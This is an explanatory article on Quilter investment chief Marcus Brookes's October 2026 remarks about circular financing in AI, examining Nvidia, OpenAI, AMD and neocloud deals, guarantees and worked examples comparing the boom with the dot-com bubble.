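# Marcus Brookes of Quilter on circular financing in AI and the dot-com comparison, October 2026

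## What Brookes said, and the terms needed to follow it

Marcus Brookes is the chief investment officer of Quilter, a British wealth manager. On Thursday 1 October 2026 he spoke about the state of financial markets at PA360 North, a conference for financial advisers in Warrington, England. Professional Adviser, the trade publication that runs the conference, covered his talk the following Monday in *AI 'circular financing' raises dot-com bubble concerns* (2026). In circular financing, a company funds a customer that then spends money on the company's products. Some of the largest companies in artificial intelligence (AI) have struck such deals. The "dot-com bubble" in the headline refers to the late 1990s, when internet and telecom shares soared before collapsing.

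### Brookes, Quilter and the conference

Quilter oversaw £157.4 billion of customers' investments at 30 June 2026, according to its own *Five point checklist for investors to counteract AI bubble narrative* (2026). Sebastian (2026) reported in *Quilter books £8.9bn core net inflow as assets hit £160bn* that the total had reached £160 billion by 21 October. The group trades under two names, Quilter and Quilter Cheviot. Quilter runs a network of financial advisers, an investment platform (the service through which customers buy and hold funds) and a range of multi-asset funds, which mix shares, bonds and other holdings. Quilter Cheviot manages portfolios for individual clients and offers financial planning.

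Brookes works on Quilter's multi-asset side, where he manages the Cirilium and Creation portfolios and the Smoothed Funds, according to the company's staff profile, *Marcus Brookes*. He joined in December 2021 from Schroders Personal Wealth. An earlier version of the profile lists him as chief executive of Quilter Investors, the group's multi-asset arm. For more than 25 years he has run multi-manager funds, which invest in other managers' funds rather than directly in shares. He told Nelson (2026), in *The Big Interview*, that his interest in the field began in the mid-1980s, when his father invested in a Hong Kong property trust on a tip and the holding fell to almost nothing within six months.

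Someone in this job has to decide how much of a customer's money to keep in American shares when a few technology companies make up so much of that market's value. That doesn't require deciding whether Nvidia, the chip designer at the centre of the AI boom, is a good company.

His audience faces the same decision on a smaller scale. Professional Adviser invited independent financial advisers, financial planners and compliance managers, among others, to hear more than 25 speakers at its *PA360 Conference North*. They choose funds for private clients, and Quilter sells diversified funds through them. Brookes therefore had a commercial reason to recommend diversification, though that doesn't affect whether the AI deals are sound.

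### What is on record from the talk

Non-members can read only the headline of Professional Adviser's article, a subheading that names Brookes, a one-sentence summary and the start of the text. The summary covers global market valuations, the risks of AI-driven concentration, and the importance of diversification. Concentration means the share of an index or portfolio made up by a few companies or one theme. In the text, the reporter, Sophia Panayi, quotes Brookes on current valuations, but the paywall cuts off the quote after its opening words, "AI is very much the heart of".

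None of those lines quotes Brookes on circular financing. The phrase appears in quotation marks in the headline, and the subheading adds only that he "discusses" at PA360 North. The natural reading is that he drew the dot-com comparison himself. It is less clear how strongly he made it, since a headline writer could use "concerns" for either a passing remark or the main argument of a talk.

The article's keywords include Nvidia, OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), data centres, the Magnificent Seven group of technology companies, Japan and emerging markets. They give a fair idea of the topics it covers, but not of what Brookes argued.

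Professional Adviser's *2026 Programme* lists his conference session as "Investing in a new world order". The description mentions record highs in equity markets, continuing questions about the durability of the "so called 'AI bubble'", and a planned discussion of whether traditional investment principles still work. This announcement cannot show what he thought in October, because it was written before the event and closely follows an earlier one. Professional Adviser had advertised a Brookes session with the same title and nearly the same description for its London conference, held on 23 April according to Professional Adviser's *PA360 Conference 2026*.

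Much of his reasoning is therefore not public. Panayi's article is the only known account of the talk, and the part open to non-members doesn't include which deals Brookes had in mind or what he thinks is wrong with them. It is also unclear whether he believes AI shares are in a bubble or only that they share one feature with the dot-com bubble, and whether he has changed Quilter's portfolios as a result. Even the members' version must leave things out, because Professional Adviser lists it as a three-minute read.

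Colleagues of Brookes have written about an AI bubble, but their statements do not establish what he thinks or what he told the advisers in Warrington. Ben Barringer, head of technology research at Quilter Cheviot, argued in Quilter's July press release that the AI trade was maturing, with revenue and usage growing alongside spending on data centres. Jensen-Humphreys, who, like Brookes, manages Cirilium and Creation portfolios, treated investment with borrowed money as a warning sign in a Quilter blog post about bubbles.

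### His view in April 2026

Brookes's views from the spring are recorded more fully. On 21 April 2026 he answered investors' questions in a webinar with Tom Stevenson of the fund manager Fidelity International. The host, Boring Money, published a summary two days later. *What Should Investors Do in Volatile Markets?* (2026) mostly paraphrases the two men.

Brookes was broadly positive about markets but acknowledged the uncertainty. On whether AI and technology shares were in a bubble and could crash, he pointed out that technology shares had already fallen back from their 2025 highs, and he asked for a more nuanced view than one verdict on the whole sector. He thought companies that own valuable data could gain from applying AI to it, but that AI might threaten firms that sell software subscriptions, such as Workday and Adobe. He also expected the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI and the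 rocket company SpaceX to sell shares to the public, bringing between £1 trillion and £3 trillion of new equity to the market. (That figure presumably refers to the companies' total value rather than the cash they would raise.) In Boring Money's account, he treated these sales as something for investors to prepare for if they wanted to take part, rather than as a danger.

For a couple of years, Quilter had held less in American shares than a neutral position would require, because of the valuations of technology companies. So Brookes was uneasy about the price of technology shares well before the Warrington talk, though by April he was acting on that concern less and moving the portfolios closer to neutral.

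Boring Money's summary does not mention circular financing. It may have been a new worry in October, or nobody may have raised it in April. American technology shares were setting records by the time of the talk, which would give a manager with his history some reason to sound more careful. But Brookes could be positive about the market as a whole and still dislike how some companies pay for their growth, and the public record does not show that he changed his mind.

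### Circular financing, vendor financing and guarantees

Suppose a chipmaker buys £10 billion of new shares in a young AI company, which spends all the money on the chipmaker's processors. The chipmaker gets its £10 billion back, but the processors cost £3 billion to make, so it ends up with £3 billion less cash. Yet it reports £10 billion of sales and £7 billion of profit (before tax and other costs), because buying shares counts as an investment, not an expense. It also owns the stake it bought for £10 billion.

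If the AI company's own customers pay enough for its services, it can buy the next batch of processors out of income, and the chipmaker's stake gains value. If they don't, the orders stop. The German broadcaster DW says that companies that have taken a supplier's money may get into difficulty if AI revenue grows too slowly, and may then stop buying. In the worst case, the chipmaker writes off its £10 billion stake. After the earlier £7 billion profit, that leaves a loss of £3 billion, which is what the processors cost to make. A large chipmaker could survive that, but its shareholders would be more disappointed to lose the £10 billion of sales they had expected every year.

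In practice, often only part of the money returns, or it passes through another company on the way. Nvidia is the usual example of circular financing. Kahn (2025) noted in *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* that Nvidia's investments in its customers have helped to create the market for its own chips. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* uses a looser definition that includes companies that "invest in each other and rely on mutual spending", whether or not the same money ends up where it started.

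Vendor financing, the older and broader term, covers any loan, investment or guarantee by which a supplier helps a customer buy from it. A carmaker that lends a driver the price of a car is providing vendor financing. Few people find this alarming, because the driver repays the loan from wages earned elsewhere. The same test for an AI company is whether it has, or will soon have, income from sources other than its suppliers.

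A guarantee is a promise to pay a customer's debts or rent if the customer cannot. Suppose the AI company wants to lease a data centre for fifteen years, but the landlord doubts the company will last that long. The chipmaker guarantees the rent, the landlord signs, and the AI company fills the building with the chipmaker's processors. The AI company pays for the processors, but no cash goes from the chipmaker to the AI company, so this is vendor financing without the circular flow. The chipmaker pays only if the AI company fails, but it would then also be losing a buyer.

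### The dot-com bubble

In the dot-com bubble, internet and telecom shares rose in the late 1990s, then collapsed from March 2000 to 2002. The Nasdaq, an American share index heavy in technology companies, peaked in March 2000 at over three times its level of less than a year and a half earlier, and by late 2002 it had fallen by three quarters (Fortune, 2025). An index that triples and then loses three quarters of its value ends a quarter below where it started, so even people who bought before the steepest part of the rise could lose money.

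During the dot-com boom, share prices were high and telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cables for traffic that had not yet arrived. The analyst Gil Luria drew a lesson from this borrowing for today's data centres in a report from Michigan Public (2025). DW also counts circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, among the factors in the crash. Comparisons of AI with the dot-com years may therefore refer to share prices, building ahead of demand on borrowed money, or circular financing, and each can occur without the others. The headline on Brookes's talk refers to circular financing, while the summary beneath it also mentions valuations.

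### The companies and the measures

The Magnificent Seven are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Fortune reported in September 2025 that together they made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. At that weight, about £100 of every £300 invested in a fund that tracks the index goes into these seven companies. This is the concentration that the summary of Brookes's talk refers to, or at least its best-known form.

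Four of the seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) are also hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators. All except Meta have large cloud businesses that rent computing power to other companies. A neocloud is a newer company, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, that rents out computing power for AI. Neoclouds depend more on outside money because they lack the advertising, retail or software profits that a hyperscaler can draw on. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from companies of both kinds, and Nvidia sells processors to nearly all of them.

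Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, or what a company has left after paying for its buildings and equipment. Capital expenditure is deducted from profit gradually but from free cash flow immediately. If a company pays £50 billion for equipment that it expects to use for five years, its profit falls by about £10 billion in each of those years, but its free cash flow falls by the full £50 billion when it pays. A company can therefore report record profits while it runs short of cash. Analysts at Morgan Stanley, an American bank, estimated that the big technology companies would spend about $3 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2028 and that their own cash flows would cover only half, Michigan Public reported in November 2025. On that estimate, lenders and other investors would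 have to supply the rest.

The forward price-earnings ratio is a share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. A £50 share with an expected profit of £2 has a ratio of 25. Investors use it to judge whether a share is expensive, and often to compare valuations with those of the dot-com years. Barringer, for instance, wrote in Quilter's July release that technology companies traded at a premium of roughly 20% to the main American market, and that their valuation multiples were well below those of March 2000.

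The ratio's weak point is that it divides by a forecast of profit. If analysts expect the invented chipmaker to repeat its £7 billion profit next year, a ratio of 25 gives a market value of £175 billion, whether the customer pays with its own money or the chipmaker's. If the orders depend on the chipmaker's money, the shares are more expensive than the ratio suggests.

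## The AI deals in which suppliers fund their customers

The free part of Professional Adviser's report does not list the deals Brookes meant, but its keywords include Nvidia and OpenAI, so deals between those two companies are the most likely candidates. Journalists and analysts call many more deals "circular", and Brookes may have meant only some of them.

A supplier can help a customer by buying shares in it, lending to it, guaranteeing its debts or rent, promising to buy computing capacity it cannot sell, or giving it shares in the supplier. Buying shares and lending require cash upfront. A guarantee requires cash only if the customer defaults, and a promise to buy capacity only if some goes unsold. Giving the customer shares requires no cash, but it reduces other shareholders' stakes in the supplier.

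| Deal | Type | Sum announced or reported | What was paid or binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 | Equity stake | Up to $100 billion | Letter of intent only; a $30 billion investment replaced it in February 2026 |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, Ohio data centres, July–August 2026 | Guarantee | Almost $250 billion, in talks | Signed in August with a cap of $105 billion; no payments by 25 October |
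| Nvidia and CoreWeave, September 2025 | Promise to buy capacity | Up to $6.3 billion | Binding until 2032; the cost depends on what CoreWeave cannot sell |
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | Shares given to a customer | Up to 160 million AMD shares | OpenAI earns them in stages |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, from 2023 | Equity stake | $10 billion | Invested; OpenAI is now a very large cloud customer |
| Amazon and Alphabet with Anthropic, from 2023 | Equity stakes | Billions from each | Invested in stages |
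| Microsoft and Nvidia with Anthropic, November 2025 | Equity stakes | Up to $5 billion and $10 billion | Both have invested; Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of cloud capacity |
| Six Wall Street firms and Nvidia's customers, August 2026 | Loans from third parties | $500 billion | Memorandums of understanding |

### Nvidia's shares in OpenAI and other customers

On 22 September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Nvidia would get shares in return for funding OpenAI's expansion, and OpenAI would have to install Nvidia's equipment before it received each payment. The companies had signed only a letter of intent, which either side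 could still abandon.

Nvidia and OpenAI did not carry out the $100 billion plan in that form. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Nvidia would put $30 billion into its new funding round, and in March Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that Nvidia would probably not invest the full $100 billion. Although Nvidia never invested that much, commentary on circular deals often treated the plan as a completed investment. The British wealth manager Charles Stanley, for example, called "Nvidia's $100bn investment in OpenAI" a prime example of a circular deal and wrote that OpenAI uses the capital to buy Nvidia's chips.

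Nvidia's accounts are a better guide to how much cash has moved. Nvidia (2026) reported buying $42.4 billion of shares in other companies in the six months to 26 July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. It does not break the purchases down by company, and some of the money will have gone to firms that buy little or nothing from Nvidia. It had promised a further $25 billion, on certain conditions, to AI developers, companies that finance data centres and other private firms, and expected to pay $18 billion of that by the end of January 2027.

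Nvidia's accounts valued all its shareholdings together at about $99 billion. That figure differs from what Nvidia paid because many of the shares have risen since it bought them. Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings in the six months to July alone.

According to DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), other recipients include the French AI developer Mistral and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Both use Nvidia's chips. SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI in February 2026, has also reportedly sought to raise $40 billion, partly to buy more Nvidia chips. Lists of circular deals sometimes include this fundraising, but it is circular only to the extent that Nvidia, rather than outside investors, supplies the money. Spending outside investors' money on chips may still be unwise.

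### The cloud companies, OpenAI and Anthropic

Suppliers were funding their AI customers before Nvidia began doing so. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI after the success of ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, and OpenAI became a key customer of Microsoft's cloud business. DW treats this as the template for later deals. Microsoft received a stake in the best-known AI developer, and OpenAI received the money and machines it needed to train larger models.

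In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement, leaving Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI and committing OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Lists of circular deals often include the $250 billion alongside the sums that suppliers have invested, but it is a customer's promise to pay a supplier, and its value depends on whether OpenAI can pay.

Microsoft's sales to OpenAI came to $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments*, a post on the blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society. (The post is openly hostile to the AI financing boom, and its author used the AI search tool Perplexity for research, but it attributes this figure to Microsoft's own disclosure.) That is more than twice Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, so most of the cash must have come from people who pay to use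 OpenAI's products and from other investors, which by 2026 included Nvidia.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has taken money from four suppliers. Amazon pledged its first $8 billion in 2023 and 2024, and Alphabet has also invested billions. Anthropic rents computing power from both companies and uses chips they design, so each can recover money from its investment. Both also compete with Nvidia in chips, which gives them another reason to want a leading AI developer using theirs.

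On 18 November 2025, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. That capacity runs on Nvidia's processors, so Nvidia could expect to benefit from Anthropic's spending without selling anything to Anthropic directly. Neither investment had a stated minimum, but DW reported in August 2026 that both companies had by then invested heavily.

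Anthropic promised $30 billion, twice the maximum that Microsoft and Nvidia together offered it. As with Microsoft and OpenAI, the suppliers' money could cover only part of the customer's bill.

### Guarantees and the Ohio data centres

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee almost $250 billion for an OpenAI data-centre project, a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the talks also covered $350 billion of financing for chips. These are the largest sums linked to a single deal between the two companies, and they dominated coverage of circular financing in the two months before Brookes spoke.

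The companies settled on a smaller deal. On 17 August Nvidia (2026) announced that SB Energy, a developer of data centres and power stations, would build, own and operate the campus in Pike County and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia would provide credit support for the first 4.25 of a planned 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. (The 10 gigawatts in the earlier reports correspond to the power stations the campus will depend on.) Patrizio (2026) reported in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* that Nvidia had cut its initial commitment from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. Nine days after the announcement, Nvidia's quarterly report put the cap at $105 billion.

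SB Energy will build the site in nine phases, and OpenAI will start paying rent on each as it opens. Nvidia's guarantee for a phase generally takes effect only when the lease on that phase begins. If OpenAI then defaults in certain ways, Nvidia must cover defined portions of the rent and power bills, but not the full cost of the site. The amount Nvidia could owe rises as phases open and falls as OpenAI works through each lease. Nvidia expects the first phase to be complete in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028.

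Nvidia's obligation also ends if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating. OpenAI does not yet have one, so it is in effect relying on Nvidia's. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* points out that this shuts the rival chip companies AMD and Broadcom out of the largest campus in OpenAI's plans.

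Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose existing investors include OpenAI and the Japanese technology group SoftBank. Nvidia will therefore own part of both OpenAI, the tenant, and SB Energy, the landlord, while also guaranteeing the rent and supplying the machines in the building. Few of the deals link the same companies in so many ways.

Nvidia has pulled back less than the drop from $250 billion to $105 billion suggests, because it kept an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts. The signed guarantee is about $25 billion a gigawatt. At the same rate, the option would add roughly $94 billion, for a total of about $199 billion. Nvidia alone decides whether to use the option, so it can wait to see how OpenAI's business develops. Nvidia did not mention the $350 billion of chip financing in the August announcement or list it among its guarantees later that month.

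Nvidia has given smaller guarantees to neoclouds. In July these covered up to $3.5 billion of data-centre rent, over terms of five to seven years, and the neoclouds had set aside $712 million to cover part of any loss if they failed to pay. The total has grown since. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) put the maximum for all of Nvidia's guarantees at $118 billion, including about $13 billion outside the Ohio project. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of them by 25 October.

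### Promises to buy unused capacity

Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud. In September 2025, it also agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers until April 2032. CoreWeave gave the agreement an initial value of $6.3 billion. Nvidia could therefore end up paying to use processors that it sold to CoreWeave.

Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity helps CoreWeave even if Nvidia never pays. A neocloud has to borrow to buy equipment before it knows how much capacity it will rent out, and a lender will offer more, or charge less, if a very profitable company has agreed to buy the rest. Nvidia gets a customer that can afford larger orders.

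By July 2026 Nvidia had made similar promises on a larger scale, reporting $36 billion of what it calls AI cloud agreements. The first $6 billion falls due in the financial year that begins in early 2027. Under these agreements a neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia commits to renting capacity from it. The neocloud may take the capacity back at any time and sell it to someone else at a better price, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. Under certain conditions, Nvidia also receives a share of what those customers pay. Fortune (2026) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had described such deals to investors as a guaranteed minimum payment.

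This is a better bargain for the neocloud than an ordinary rental contract, because the neocloud can leave when prices are high but Nvidia can't leave when they are low. How much it will cost Nvidia depends on demand in 2027 and later. In August, Nvidia's management said on the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers were fully using its systems in every cloud it serves. The promises should cost Nvidia little while that remains true, but they are meant to cover years when the systems might not be fully used.

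Nvidia has also signed some leases itself, committing $20 billion to data centres that it doesn't plan to occupy, on terms of about fifteen years. The leases begin in its 2028 and 2029 financial years, and Nvidia expects to pass them on to other companies before or after they start. Nvidia is the tenant from the start and will owe the rent if no other company takes them over, whereas under the Ohio guarantee it pays only if OpenAI defaults.

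### Loans, and the $500 billion plan

Straightforward lending plays a smaller part in Nvidia's accounts than the other methods. The clearest example is extra time to pay. Customers normally pay shortly after delivery, but Nvidia has allowed some that were building large data centres between 90 days and a year. Only customers with investment-grade credit, meaning those that rating agencies consider fairly safe, qualify, which excludes the young companies that cause most of the worry about circular financing.

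Even so, the sums are growing. Customers owed Nvidia $63 billion at the end of July, up from $38 billion six months earlier (Tunguz, 2026). The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculated that the average wait for payment had lengthened from 45 to 60 days (Tunguz, 2026). Higher sales explain some of the increase in the amount owed, but they would not by themselves lengthen the wait.

In August 2026 Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR announced an effort to raise a much larger sum, $500 billion, to lend to Nvidia's customers. Nvidia would introduce a customer to one of the six firms, which would provide the finance. Customers would get cheaper or easier credit, the lenders would earn interest on a new kind of loan, and Nvidia would sell more processors without lending the money itself. Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, said the idea had come from Huang.

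The six firms have not set aside $500 billion. IEEE ComSoc noted that the joint announcement referred only to memorandums of understanding. In its summary of the quarter, Nvidia described the money as third-party capital that the firms would mobilise "over time, subject to definitive agreements". At the end of August, the plan was therefore at roughly the same stage as the $100 billion investment in OpenAI had been in September 2025.

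The plan would count as vendor financing if Nvidia agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses, but the announcement left open whether it would. Huang said that the lenders would assess the loans independently. IEEE ComSoc calls the plan a vendor-financing mechanism because Nvidia helps its customers get the money for its products, even though the capital comes from others. That stretches the term, as it would to say that a carmaker financed a car by referring the buyer to a bank.

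Nvidia's money and the lenders' money are also not entirely separate. KKR's chief executives described Nvidia as a founding investor in the KKR venture Helix Digital Infrastructure, and Nvidia's July accounts include $3.3 billion of investments in companies that finance infrastructure. The $3.3 billion is well under 1% of the $500 billion, and nothing in the announcement ties Helix to the new loans.

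### AMD's shares for OpenAI

On 6 October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor in AI processors, announced that OpenAI would buy enough AMD processors to fill 6 gigawatts of data centres. In exchange, and at no cash cost to itself, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million new AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each.

OpenAI earns the shares in batches as it installs AMD's processors, and the later batches also require AMD's share price to reach rising targets. OpenAI would earn the first batch with the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026. If OpenAI earned all the shares, it would become one of AMD's largest shareholders.

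This resembles a discount that AMD pays in shares. If AMD's shares traded at $200, OpenAI's full 160 million would be worth $32 billion, and it could sell them to buy processors. AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost, since each would own a smaller fraction of the company. If enthusiasm for AI faded and AMD's share price fell, OpenAI would need more help, but its shares would be worth less and the remaining targets would be out of reach.

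Nvidia has more bargaining power and has received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, instead of granting them. In the quarter to July 2026 it acquired warrants in publicly traded companies that it did not name, and valued them at $824 million.

### Following the money around one loop

In the loop that commentators describe most often, Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays a cloud provider, and the cloud provider buys Nvidia's chips. Charles Stanley gives two versions, one through CoreWeave and one through Oracle, which buys Nvidia's chips for OpenAI's data centres. Each link in the CoreWeave version exists. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, which by September 2025 had agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion for computing power. CoreWeave fills its data centres with Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave.

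Invented numbers make it easier to see how the cash travels:

1. Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in OpenAI.
2. OpenAI signs a five-year contract to rent computing power from CoreWeave for $6 billion, or $1.2 billion a year. The other $4 billion goes on salaries, electricity and other suppliers.
3. CoreWeave shows the contract to its banks, borrows $4 billion and buys processors from Nvidia.
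4. Nvidia records $4 billion of sales.

At the end of the first year, Nvidia has paid out $10 billion and received $4 billion, but the $4 billion came from CoreWeave's banks. Only $1.2 billion of Nvidia's own money has reached CoreWeave, which will use it to pay interest and running costs and to repay some of the debt. The loop can therefore work without Nvidia getting its own dollars back, as long as OpenAI's contract looks sound enough for a bank to lend against. Nvidia's investment helps make the contract look sound.

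If OpenAI stopped paying after two years, CoreWeave would still owe its banks and would have to find another customer. If it couldn't, and if Nvidia had promised to buy its unused capacity, Nvidia would have to pay to use processors it had made itself. It would also have been a shareholder in both OpenAI and CoreWeave.

In practice, nobody can trace the money this neatly. OpenAI pools Nvidia's investment with money from subscriptions, business sales and other investors, and pays all its bills from that pool, so it makes little sense to ask which dollar paid CoreWeave. It is more useful to ask whether OpenAI could have signed the contract without Nvidia's investment, though an outsider can only estimate the answer.

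This loop also doesn't account for most of Nvidia's sales. Fortune reported Kress's forecast that AI developers would provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. In the six months to July, Nvidia spent the equivalent of 24% of its revenue on shares. Even if all of that money had gone to customers who immediately spent it on Nvidia's products, which is very unlikely, more than three quarters of its sales would have been paid for with other money. That calculation leaves out guarantees and promises to buy capacity, which can lead to orders financed by banks.

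### Why the headline totals mislead

Several large totals had been published by the time of Brookes's talk. In July Bloomberg counted more than $750 billion of Nvidia deals. Tunguz arrived at $581 billion in August. After Nvidia's next results, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put the company's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. DW wrote that OpenAI had struck deals worth close to $1 trillion. None of these totals is the amount that suppliers have given their customers, and they can't meaningfully be added together.

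Much of the money in Nvidia's totals is going to its suppliers rather than its customers. Its July accounts list $366 billion of future commitments, including $279 billion for the memory, manufacturing and other supplies it needs to make its own products. These orders carry a risk, since Nvidia will have to pay for at least some of the components even if its customers cancel, but they don't fund anyone's purchase of a processor. Tunguz's total also includes supply commitments, along with leases, guarantees and $101 billion of shares.

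The Bloomberg count may have the same weakness. AInauten's *Nvidia's $750 Billion in Deals Reignite Circular AI Fears*, a short summary of Bloomberg's report, describes the deals as ones Nvidia was "preparing" and does not list them. The guarantee of almost $250 billion for OpenAI and a partnership with the South Korean conglomerate SK Group, which DW valued at up to $500 billion, were both in the news that summer and would together come to about $750 billion. That may be a coincidence, but if Bloomberg did include SK, two thirds of its total concerned a group best known in AI for selling memory chips to Nvidia. The OpenAI figure was also out of date within a month, when Nvidia signed for $105 billion.

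Double-counting adds to the problem. Suppose a tenant agrees to pay $10 billion in rent for a data centre. The lease allows the developer to borrow $8 billion to build it, and a chipmaker guarantees $6 billion of the rent. A journalist could report three deals worth $24 billion. Yet if all goes well, the tenant has to earn only the $10 billion of rent, because the developer repays the loan out of the rent and the guarantee expires unused. Adding a supplier's investment to the purchases it pays for is also double-counting.

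The totals also cover very different periods. The Ohio leases run for 20 years from 2028 at the earliest, whereas Nvidia's share purchases took place within six months. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, about equal to the $118 billion ceiling on all its guarantees. It would come close to paying that much only if OpenAI defaulted after all nine phases in Ohio had opened and several neoclouds also failed.

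## The argument that supplier money inflates sales and spreads losses

Nothing on record shows why Brookes raised circular financing with the advisers, but others have explained the worry in detail. Smith (2025), an economics blogger, separates two fears in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* One is that the deals inflate companies' revenue, so that investors overpay for their shares or lend them too much. The other is that the deals tie the companies so closely together that trouble at one spreads to the rest. Smith wasn't very alarmed by either. People who are alarmed tend to connect the two, arguing that inflated sales encourage the borrowing and promises that later spread the losses.

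### How the deals could feed a boom

Suppose a young AI company wants $10 billion of chips, but banks and outside investors will give it only $4 billion. If the chipmaker puts in the other $6 billion, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales instead of $4 billion. Tully (2025), in *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it’s showing cracks*, quotes Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities, then the only analyst with a "sell" rating on Nvidia, as saying, "Nvidia is buying demand here."

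Investors can ordinarily infer from a purchase that the buyer, or its lender, thought the goods were worth the price. This inference is weaker when the seller supplies the money, because the seller profits from the sale itself.

If investors take the larger sales figure at face value, they pay more for the chipmaker's shares. The chipmaker can then fund its next deal by selling fewer new shares or borrowing more cheaply. With a famous backer and more chips, the customer can also raise money from others at a higher valuation, which increases the value of the chipmaker's stake.

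Lenders can add to the effect. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), a working paper from the Chicago Booth business school, calls long-term commitments to buy computing power "quasi-credit". These commitments support the value of the companies that will supply the computing power, which lets those companies borrow more to build more data centres. If investors doubt the commitments, the companies lose value and find it harder to borrow or to refinance old debts.

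Wallstreetcn's *In-depth Analysis* (2026), a Chinese news summary of research by Morgan Stanley's analysts, describes another link. When one supplier buys shares in an AI developer, the developer has more cash to pay its other suppliers, so those suppliers can also take on more debt.

How far this happens depends on whether investors and lenders see through the deals, and evidence from 2025 suggests that they partly did. Smith noticed that Nvidia's share price did not jump when the company announced its plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, though investors may have expected something of the kind. CoreWeave borrowed against its contract with OpenAI, but Tully reports that the loans cost it more than 8% a year, so the banks evidently did not treat OpenAI's promise as safe.

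### A worked example

The table compares the invented chipmaker's investment in a customer with an ordinary sale, in which the customer pays with its own money. The figures are in dollars and exclude tax and all other costs.

| $ billion | Customer's own money | Chipmaker's money |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of making the chips | 3 | 3 |
| Profit | 7 | 7 |
| Cash from operations | 7 | 7 |
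| Free cash flow | 7 | 7 |
| Spent on shares in the customer | 0 | 10 |
| Change in total cash | +7 | −3 |
| Stake held at the end, at cost | 0 | 10 |

The two sales look identical in the accounts down to free cash flow. Buying shares in another company doesn't count as capital expenditure, so an investor has to read further down to find that the chipmaker has $3 billion less cash than it started with. Nvidia's free cash flow likewise excludes its $42.4 billion of share purchases in the six months to July 2026.

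If investors expect the $7 billion of profit every year and value the chipmaker at 25 times earnings, its market value rises by $175 billion, or $17.50 for each dollar it put into the customer. The chipmaker could then pay for another $10 billion investment by selling new shares worth less than 6% of that gain.

But the profit recurs only if the customer returns each year with more money. If the chipmaker supplies that money every time, after five years it will have reported $35 billion of profit, spent $15 billion of its cash, and acquired stakes that cost $50 billion. Whether it has made any money depends on what those stakes are worth.

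A careful analyst would notice this and might refuse to pay 25 times earnings for such a profit. The chipmaker would still have a reason to do the deal, because it recovers its costs even if the $10 billion stake proves to be worth only $3 billion. An outside investor who paid the same price would have lost 70%. The chipmaker can therefore afford to back customers that outsiders would sensibly turn down, and the higher its profit margin, the weaker those customers can be. Tully puts Nvidia's gross margin at nearly 80% in its 2025 financial year, so the invented chipmaker's 70% is plausible.

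That reasoning holds only if the chipmaker has spare chips. If another buyer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, backing the weaker customer costs the chipmaker the full $10 billion.

### If the customer fails

Suppose the customer also takes $2 billion of chips on credit before it collapses. The chipmaker then loses as an investor, a lender and a seller. It writes off its $10 billion stake and the $2 billion the customer owes, and it loses expected sales of $10 billion a year.

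The write-offs come to $12 billion. The chipmaker had already reported $8.4 billion of profit on the chips, so its overall loss is $3.6 billion.

The lost sales cost the chipmaker's shareholders far more. If they had priced in $7 billion of profit a year, the $175 billion they added to the company's value would disappear, which is almost fifty times the cash it lost. Anyone who held the shares throughout gives up only a gain that had little basis, but people who bought near the top lose their own savings.

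Other companies would suffer as well. Tully describes a slump in which AI companies can't pay for the data centres they have rented. Neoclouds then default, and lenders reclaim and resell the processors that secured their loans. The chipmaker would lose a customer and have to compete with its own used products.

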